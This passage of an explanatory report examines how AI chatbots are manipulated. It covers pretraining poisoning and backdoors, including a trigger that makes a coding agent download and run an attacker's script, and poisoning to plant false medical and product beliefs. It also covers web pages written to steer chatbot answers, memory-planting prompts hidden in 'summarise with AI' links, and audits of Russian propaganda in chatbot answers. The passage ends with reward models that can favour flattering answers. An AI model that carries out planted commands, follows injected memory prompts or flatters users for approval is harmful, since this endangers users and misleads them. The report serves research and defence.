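The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. They were enough to backdoor both, so success did not depend on their share of the data. An attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to reach the same share in the largest model as in the smallest. The backdoor also tended to appear at about the same stage of training in models of each size, after they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

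Souly and colleagues checked this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed the training of an existing model instead of starting from scratch. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers have published copies saved at many stages of training. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that switched language, again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

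The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch. The training program adjusts the model's weights once per batch, so fifty poisoned samples in a single batch contribute to only one adjustment. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The need for extra samples would rarely hinder a real attacker, whose pages would probably end up far apart in the training data.

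The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

*attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the dataset, *p* is how many of them are poisoned, and the success rate is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complied with. According to the formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so it would be unwise to extend this one to much larger datasets.

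The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of all three sizes. But in the smallest dataset, they reduced the number needed from 90 to 20 just by making each adjustment to the weights 16 times larger. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one backdoor and one set of training conditions, and even there the real minimum was somewhere between 100 and 250.

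Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because developers collect text from more places while the attacker needs no more documents than for a smaller model. This is plausible, but their largest model is small by current standards, and nobody has published a test on a model as large as the leading commercial ones. Their poisoned documents were also unusually easy to spot, because they broke off into hundreds of random tokens, and quality filters are meant to remove pages like that.

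### Whether post-training removes a backdoor

The 72 models had only been pretrained. A chatbot also goes through post-training, and a backdoor that disappears at that stage would never reach its users. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a realistic chatbot.

Some of the researchers' smaller experiments suggest that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. After planting the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they had too few runs to explain why. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, fine-tuning on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

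The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples removed the backdoor almost completely. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. This was an easy test for the defender, because the researchers knew the unwanted behaviour was writing in German and trained directly against it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted might never include the right examples.

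In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested which effects of poisoning survive more realistic post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from an open dataset. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on clean data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The poisoned documents imitated conversations with a chatbot. A real attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations, so the researchers wrote these documents in the formats of five existing models and used a different format for their own chatbots.

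The gibberish backdoor survived post-training. Some of the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish every time the prompt contained the trigger, but otherwise answered as coherently as clean models. The paper suggests that a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to stop chatbots from using them.

A second backdoor also survived. It made the chatbot repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a confidential system prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more of that text than a carefully written request did from clean models.

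However, a backdoor meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but a safety classifier found no consistent sign that they were more harmful. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training could leave a backdoor intact, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, because they were trained on only about 5% of the text normally used for models of this type. If so, the same attack might still work on stronger models.

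Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison only with their most effective attack, the gibberish backdoor. It still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens. The paper's summary mentions this figure prominently, but it applies only to that attack, and the study did not test how little poison the others need.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the training data. They multiply Carlini and colleagues' estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia is open to malicious edits by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their dataset, which gives 0.27%. But the 6.5% is an estimate of how often single edits would succeed, so an attacker would have to try to edit practically every article to control that much of Wikipedia. The calculation therefore doesn't show that an attacker could control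 0.1% of the data, though this may still be possible by other routes.

### Planting a command in an agent

A backdoor could do more damage than producing gibberish if the model runs in an agent, a program that lets a model take actions such as running commands on the user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a command that downloads a script from an attacker's address and runs it. The attacker could change what the attack does at any time by rewriting the script, without altering the model again.

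They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. Poison again made up 0.1% of the data, which in their main design was about half a million short documents, all written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training, learning first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from practice on command-line tasks that a program could check.

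The more successful trigger was a type of file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need access to those machines. The researchers gave each agent 995 requests containing paths of this type, none of which had appeared in the poison. They ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if at least one output contained the planted command. Averaged over three training runs for each model, the attack success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest.

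The counting rule makes a large difference. If an agent produces the command with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries is:

*1 − (1 − p)^32*

Even with *p* at 2%, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is about 48%. The success rates per try were 50.9% for the largest model, 10.9% for the middle one and 0.7% for the smallest. Hu and colleagues prefer to count over 32 tries because an attacker can try many times with many users and may need only one success. That is reasonable from the attacker's point of view, but the single-try rate is a better guide to what happens when one person makes one request. Some requests were also much riskier than others. If every request to the middle model had carried the same 10.9% risk, about 97% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only about half did.

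Post-training did not remove this backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate over 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on clean example answers, then barely changed in the remaining stages. The rate probably rose because the pretrained model had already learned the planted command but didn't yet know how to respond in the agent's format, and clean post-training taught it to issue commands.

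The other trigger was a rare sequence of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. It was much less effective, with success rates over 32 tries of 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1% from the largest model to the smallest. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking triggers are more dangerous, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they tested the two triggers on different tasks. The requests with file paths were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. For the rare sequence, they deliberately left out requests to download or install anything.

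The evidence that the file path triggers the command is incomplete. After post-training, the poisoned agents never produced the planted command on a standard set of command-line tasks without either trigger, and models trained without poison never produced it at all. But the paper doesn't report a test of the poisoned agents on setup requests with other companies' paths. Some agents might run the attacker's script on those requests too, which would make the backdoor more harmful but also easier to notice.

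The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds. Some imitated conversations in which the agent responds to the trigger with the command, much like those that Zhang and colleagues had used. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as change logs and forum answers, that mentioned as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. In the largest model, the factual texts gave the 92.7% success rate, while the imitated conversations gave only 3.2%. The researchers think clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but not a stated fact, because nothing in the post-training data contradicts the fact. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. The more effective documents are also harder for developers to filter out, because one false sentence in a change log is much harder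 to detect than a page that resembles a chatbot transcript.

The main experiment suggests that larger models learn more from the same poison, although results for the smaller models varied widely between training runs. The middle model's success rate over 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The higher success rate in larger models is weak evidence about whether an attacker needs a constant number of documents, because all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. The number of poisoned documents therefore never varied separately from their share of the training data.

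Hu and colleagues varied the number of documents in some extra runs, but had the resources for only one run of each combination. Five of these runs, covering all three model sizes, used 250 poisoned documents in a training set matched to the model's size. After post-training, none of the five models produced the planted command. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced it for 1.4% of requests over 32 tries. With 50,000, the success rates for the rare trigger were 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These rates are too erratic to show a trend.

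These failures are consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour and measured it before any post-training. But they show that the number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish is a poor guide to the number needed for a behaviour an attacker would want. No one yet knows whether that larger number also stays constant as training sets grow.

### Planted preferences and false beliefs

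The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study taught models to write gibberish or switch language after a trigger. No one who asked an ordinary question would have noticed a difference. The study did not test whether 250 web pages can change what a large model states as fact, though people sometimes take the 250-document result to mean this. It also leaves open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents.

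A changed belief is more useful than a backdoor for influencing the public because it needs no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject. However, the model's other training data can weaken the effect.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to plant beliefs in pretraining. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as two brands of printer, and picked one of each pair at random as the favourite. They also chose 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller, and always favoured the wrong answer. For each pair they wrote 50 questions, used 40 in the poisoned conversations and kept 10 for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the chatbot assigned a higher probability to a prepared answer favouring their choice than to one favouring the alternative.

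After post-training, the poisoned chatbots favoured the planted answers more often than clean chatbots did, for both products and facts. The paper gives the size of the effect only in charts. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrongly said that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both states to support the claim.

This is good evidence that poison in pretraining can produce lasting false beliefs, even about facts that many unpoisoned pages state correctly. But the poison amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used for their 250 documents. Those tokens covered only 100 comparisons and about 4,000 different questions, so each short conversation must have recurred many times. Removing duplicates, as developers commonly do, would probably have removed much of the poison. A careful attacker could avoid this by rewording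 each copy, which is easy with a language model, but would still have to publish an enormous amount of text.

The test also favored the poison. Ordinary web pages give the heights of mountains, but few compare two famous mountains in question-and-answer form, so on questions in that form the planted conversations probably faced less competition than the number of ordinary pages suggests. The test also compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which can reveal a slight preference that might not change what the chatbot writes.

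In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested a much smaller amount of poisoned medical data. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government agency AHRQ. The dataset was the Pile, which includes good medical sources, and the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one experiment, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

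That is a much weaker effect than a backdoor produces, although Alber and colleagues used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures, but a weaker effect would make sense if accurate articles partly offset the false ones. Even a small increase in harmful answers could matter in medicine, because a chatbot that answers millions of health questions would give those answers to many people, and nobody would need to know a trigger.

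Subjects with little honest text should be easier to poison. A few hundred poisoned pages might be most of what the web contains about a new supplement or a minor local politician, so very little text would contradict the false claims. None of these experiments measured how the number of poisoned pages needed changes with the amount of honest text. The closest evidence is the experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which 6,400 scripted news articles shifted the answers of a small model that had seen very little other Chinese text.

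The poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that discusses the experiment. Another review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, sensibly concludes that developers shouldn't rely mainly on good scores on such tests to show that a medical model is safe. A test that mostly covers other subjects will rarely reveal a few planted falsehoods about vaccines.

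Alber and colleagues therefore also developed a way to screen the model's answers. It checks the medical claims in an answer against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between items such as drugs, diseases and side effects. Claims that the database doesn't support are flagged. The screening caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

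This screening checks the answer itself, so nobody needs to find the poisoned documents or even know that they exist. It would probably work well for our question about a painkiller and alcohol, since such databases record drug interactions. But it needs a trustworthy database that covers the subject, and if the database is out of date, the screening will flag new findings as errors. No comparable database could settle which of two printers is better or whether a government deserves its citizens' support.

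## Manipulating the pages a chatbot reads when it answers

Early in 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented, ahead of made-up rivals and real reporters who had agreed to appear. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were presenting his claim as fact, and only Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

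Germain only had to get the chatbots to read one page while they were answering, which anyone with a website can try to do. The models' weights never changed, so he didn't need hundreds of documents or a developer about to train a new model.

### How one page can decide an answer

A chatbot that searches the web usually works in four steps. First, it turns the user's message into one or more search queries. For example, if a user asks "can I have a beer with these?" about a painkiller, it might search for the drug's name and "alcohol". A search engine then ranks pages by how well they match the query and by signs of quality, such as links from other sites. Next, the system adds passages from a few of the highest-ranking pages to the model's input. Finally, the model summarises those passages, sometimes with links.

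The user's wording can affect which pages the system selects. A question that contains a false claim tends to produce a search query that contains it too, and the pages that best match that query are often the ones that make the claim. The model may detect contradictions between pages, but only if the system has selected pages that disagree.

In training, 250 false pages about a painkiller would have to compete with every honest page the developer collected. In a search, they only have to rank among the few pages the system reads. If it reads five pages and three are false, the false ones are a majority, even if thousands of honest pages rank below them. An attacker would still have to outrank hospitals and regulators for a common painkiller, but may have no competition in a data void, which is a topic on which reliable sources have published little. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become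 the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for Germain's topic, which made it easy to dominate.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes how Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider soon tried to displace him as champion. She published a page that ranked her first after a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tested still named him. He thinks his claim had an advantage because a few blogs and his own BBC article had repeated it by then, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. The attempt may have failed for other reasons, but if he is right, debunking a false claim can make chatbots more likely to repeat it.

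None of this shows that a single page can change an answer on a well-covered subject. Germain expects chatbots to do well on questions about Plato, where many sources agree, and worse on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news.

### Companies that write for chatbots

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimisation, the business of getting pages to rank highly in search results. In a newer branch of that business, generative engine optimisation (GEO), practitioners try to get companies mentioned in chatbot answers.

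One simple method is for a company to publish a list of the best products of its kind and put its own at the top. Germain used this method as a joke. In an interview, he said a study had found that ChatGPT cited lists like this in about 44% of cases when asked for the best of something, but he didn't name the study, so the figure is only a rough guide. He also found AI answers that took reviews of a medical product from a company's fake study, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles.

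A company that ranks itself first isn't necessarily lying, and search engines have always shown such pages. Someone who visits the company's site can see who wrote the list and discount it, but a chatbot's summary often leaves out the author, and Germain says people click on links much less than they used to. Some of these answers amount to advertising that the chatbot's developer hasn't sold, and the developer may not know who paid for it.

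Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. They have a reason to fix it, since bad recommendations could drive users away, but users will only leave if they notice. Someone who buys mediocre accounting software on a chatbot's advice may never find out that the advice came from the seller.

### Recommendations planted in memory

A company can also try to change what a chatbot remembers about a user. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) explains how promotional prompts behind "summarise with AI" buttons do this. The button opens the user's own assistant through a link that contains a prompt. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this as a preference, it can affect answers in later conversations unrelated to the page.

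A prompt in a link gets around rules like OpenAI's that give text on web pages no authority over the model. The prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, so the assistant has good reason to follow it.

All the companies Microsoft identified were real businesses. Several worked in health or finance, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive prompts, companies tried to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, which make it about as easy as installing a plugin. Promoters of these tools call the technique an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

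Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure how many succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. On the other hand, the researchers found their 50 examples by reviewing links in emails, so they would have missed links that appeared only in buttons on websites.

A planted memory reaches only one account, but unlike a planted page, it doesn't have to win a place in every new search.

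### The dispute over Russian "grooming"

The best-known claims about this kind of manipulation concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with some pages in Common Crawl. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. NewsGuard treated this as evidence that "LLM grooming" was working.

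NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims using three styles of prompt, which it called innocent, leading and malign, and got 450 answers, according to UNITED24 Media. A malign prompt imitates someone who wants help spreading a falsehood, so it tests whether the chatbot will cooperate with a propagandist. An ordinary user who asks whether a story is true faces a different risk, and a single average over all three styles can't separate the two.

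NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news 30.9% of the time, close to the 33% rate for the Pravda claims. The two audits used different questions and slightly different sets of chatbots, but the similarity suggests that much of the 33% reflects chatbots' tendency at the time to repeat false claims, whoever had spread them.

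In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (October 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues disputed NewsGuard's interpretation. They criticised the company for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. They then ran their own audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok.

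They wrote 13 prompts in English. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories that had appeared only on Pravda sites. They entered each prompt in four separate sessions per chatbot, in both Manchester and Bern:

*13 prompts × 4 chatbots × 4 sessions × 2 cities = 416 answers*

Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

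The prompts based on obscure Pravda stories produced 20 of the 34 citations, or one for every eight answers. NewsGuard's prompts produced the other 14, and the prompts about well-known claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids were the likely cause, arguing that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda on all kinds of subjects.

That last step is the weakest part of their argument. Somebody who wanted to influence chatbots would do best where nobody else had published, so successful grooming could easily produce the same pattern. A data void explains why a chatbot picks a page, and grooming is one reason why the page might exist. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the story. This is reasonable evidence that the network isn't aiming at particular gaps,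 but a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many of them anyway.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) found much higher rates for data voids. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. In the 128 answers each model gave about false or contested claims, Claude repeated the claim 70% of the time and Mistral 71%.

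A chatbot can repeat a false claim without endorsing it. Asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral said in one answer that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Only Mistral's answer would have misled a reader who took it at face value.

Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These figures are still high, but the questions were chosen because they were likely to cause problems, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users get such answers.

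Other audits counted the sources that chatbots cited. ISD, a British think tank, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in autumn 2025, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. Desmarais (2025), in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, reports that ISD asked more than 300 neutral, biased and malicious questions, and that answers to the biased and malicious ones cited Russian sources more often.

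In July 2026, Demos, another British think tank, published a test of 50 propaganda narratives from ten articles by a single outlet under EU sanctions, including the claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), Gemini was among the chatbots that cited the outlet, and Demos warned that states such as Russia could use the GEO industry. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, reports that about one in six answers went along with the stories. The critic accepts this finding but objects that it doesn't prove Demos's further claim that Russia designed the sites to influence chatbots.

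The table compares these results with those of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga, which studied Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies published the centre's results in *LLM grooming, measured* in November 2026.

| Audit | What it asked about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, in three styles of prompt | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
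| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Pro-Kremlin claims, some obscure and some well known | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| ISD, autumn 2025 | The war in Ukraine, with neutral and slanted questions | Answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Demos, July 2026, as described by flyingpenguin | 50 narratives from one sanctioned outlet | Answers that went along with the story | About 17% |
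| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims chosen from data voids | Answers that repeated the claim | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election, in Russian | Answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% |

Most of these percentages cannot be compared directly because the audits counted different things. Claude's answer about Volnoye would count as a success for Russia in an audit that counted citations of state media or repeated claims, but not in one that counted answers supporting the claim.

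The failure rates on Pravda claims also differ in how they count refusals. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a rate of 24%, which includes answers in which the chatbot declined to respond. The original audit's 33% excludes them. DW reports that chatbots in the original audit gave the correct facts in less than half of their answers and refused to answer in the rest of the cases where they didn't confirm the claim. With refusals included, the original failure rate was therefore over 50%, so the drop was much larger than the one from 33% to 24%, unless the later questions were easier.

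Chatbots also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. When the Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the answers ranged from reporting no evidence that Russia had captured it to stating the capture as fact. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, whether Gemini supported a claim changed between two sessions about 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. One bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot usually behaves.

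### Why the language of the question matters

The StratCom study is the largest of these audits and the most useful for understanding how chatbots choose sources. It covered 18,263 answers about the Latvian election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. Hostile-state sources appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones.

In September, before the full results were out, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, told a Latvian magazine that someone had most likely poisoned language models deliberately in connection with the election, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026). He argued that the cause seemed to be specific to Latvia because a similar test in another country hadn't produced the same results.

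The centre's own report does not support him. Its researchers found no increase in hostile sources as the election approached. An operation aimed at the vote would probably have caused one. They also repeated the test for the Swedish election, bringing the total to 31,739 answers. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian-language answers about Sweden but in no more than 0.6% of those in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues concluded that the difference came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, and that Latvia's Russian-language media made it larger.

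The likely mechanism is that a question in Russian tends to produce a search in Russian, and the Russian state has spent decades filling the Russian-language web with its own material. This could happen even if the state never planned for chatbots, just as Chinese state newspapers may have influenced models' training unintentionally. The assistants mostly cited openly official sources such as Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources were to the Pravda network.

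ISD's *Talking Points*, by contrast, found that language made little difference. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in German and French. But ISD tested only western European languages, and it asked about a war that Russian state media cover constantly in all of them, whereas they publish much less in Swedish about a Swedish election.

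The StratCom study also weakens the idea that data voids are the whole explanation, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. More than half of the answers about history, language and minorities cited a hostile source. These topics may be well documented in Latvian and English but much less so in Russian, outside media that Moscow controls or influences. They would then be data voids only in Russian. The study's figures neither confirm nor rule this out.

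The wording of the question also affected which sources were cited. When the researchers asked in neutral terms about minority-language rights, 56.7% of answers cited a hostile source, compared with 80% when they asked about discrimination against Russian speakers. This would be expected if the user's words end up in the search query, since Russian state media write a great deal about "discrimination" in Latvia.

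The differences between assistants were just as large. On Russian-language questions about Latvia, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI Search in 16.8%. The rates for the two Google products differed widely, so a company's choices about each product evidently matter a great deal.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual and did not show that they had changed anyone's vote. The more serious problem is that readers often couldn't tell where the information came from. Only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on certain Russian state media named the outlet in the text. A voter could therefore read that "observers" have criticised Latvia's language law without being able to tell whether those observers work for the Kremlin.

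Chatbots rank differently in tests of what they endorse. Researchers at the Institute of the Estonian Language tested models with Kremlin narratives in Estonian, English and Russian and found Anthropic's among the most resistant, according to ERR News' *Estonian study finds AI models still vulnerable to propaganda prompts*. Claude can therefore cite Russian state sources often without readily agreeing with them. The language of the question made little difference to the best models' answers, but weaker models did up to 15 percentage points worse in some languages and had the most trouble with Russian.

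In a study by the group Policy Genome, the Chinese model DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian-language answers but was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian (Euronews, 2026). For Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, the figure in Russian was 86%, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. Yandex has to comply with Russian censorship, so Alice's answers can't be attributed to grooming by outside websites.

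### What the Pravda network has achieved

Some people behind Russian propaganda quite likely want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German Pravda site and concluded that it published them mainly for chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming", was more careful. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers to the Pravda network's "potential intent".

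There is much less evidence that it works. In NDR's own test, chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two of 30 queries. In the StratCom study, the network accounted for 1% of hostile citations, and Alyukov and colleagues got chatbots to cite it mostly by asking about its own obscure stories.

These counts of links to Pravda miss false stories that pass through other sites before a chatbot finds them. An article in Lawfare describes how narratives from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread so widely through fringe sites that they turned up in search results. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) found no direct propaganda sources in chatbots' Latvian answers, but did find Kremlin messages in some of the Wikipedia articles the chatbots cited. Links can also be incomplete for technical reasons. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways but gave citations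 for only one, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

These indirect routes could make the network's real influence larger than 1%, but nobody has measured by how much. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the European Union. It multiplies survey data on who uses chatbots for news by the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches, an assumed number of answers per visit and a rate of Russian influence. An error in any of these carries through to the total. "Russian-influenced" is also a broad category, and the StratCom results suggest that many such answers would be accurate but cite a Russian source.

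Deliberate campaigns can get falsehoods into chatbots' answers by creating a new subject. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared that accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A new accusation is a data void until reporters check it, and close to an election that delay may be long enough to influence voters.

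Countries other than Russia also have an interest in influencing what chatbots read. According to reports in 2026, the website of a "Hanover Institute" was written for chatbots under a disclosed Israeli contract. A contract is better evidence of intent than a large number of articles, but it doesn't show that any chatbot used the site.

Developers could block known propaganda sites. The Global Disinformation Index tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but blocking the sites didn't solve the problem.

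Alyukov and colleagues would rather address the shortage of reliable material, by supporting reporting on neglected subjects and having search engines warn the chatbot when they find few reliable sources. The warning seems more practical for something like the Talarico video, because a search engine can detect that good sources are scarce before anyone has had time to write them.

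## Changing a model through feedback and further training

A developer can change the model itself through post-training, the first part of the adjustable layer. The change can affect every user's answers, even when the chatbot doesn't search the web, whereas a planted web page only works if a search finds it. Post-training depends on people's judgements of which answers are good, so anyone who supplies those judgements has some influence over the model too.

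### How ratings change the weights

Post-training usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate. Good examples take a long time to write, and it is easier to say which of two answers is better. In preference training, the model therefore writes two answers to the same question and a person picks one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. This formula connects the scores to the choices:

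*P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)*

Here *r(A)* is the score of answer A. If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked by a person. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made, without any information about their reasons. If raters prefer a confident answer about a painkiller to a careful one, confident answers will score higher.

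The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If this goes on too long, the chatbot can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

*objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model*

The distance (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If training fully achieves this objective, the odds between any two answers change as follows:

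*new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)*

Developers often combine several scores into one reward. Suppose a user writes that he has mixed his painkiller with beer for years and feels fine. A sound answer warns him about his liver and scores 0.8 for quality but only 0.4 for user approval. A flattering answer tells him he knows his own body best and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If the developer adds approval to quality with a weight of *w*, the totals are:

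*sound answer: 0.8 + 0.4w*

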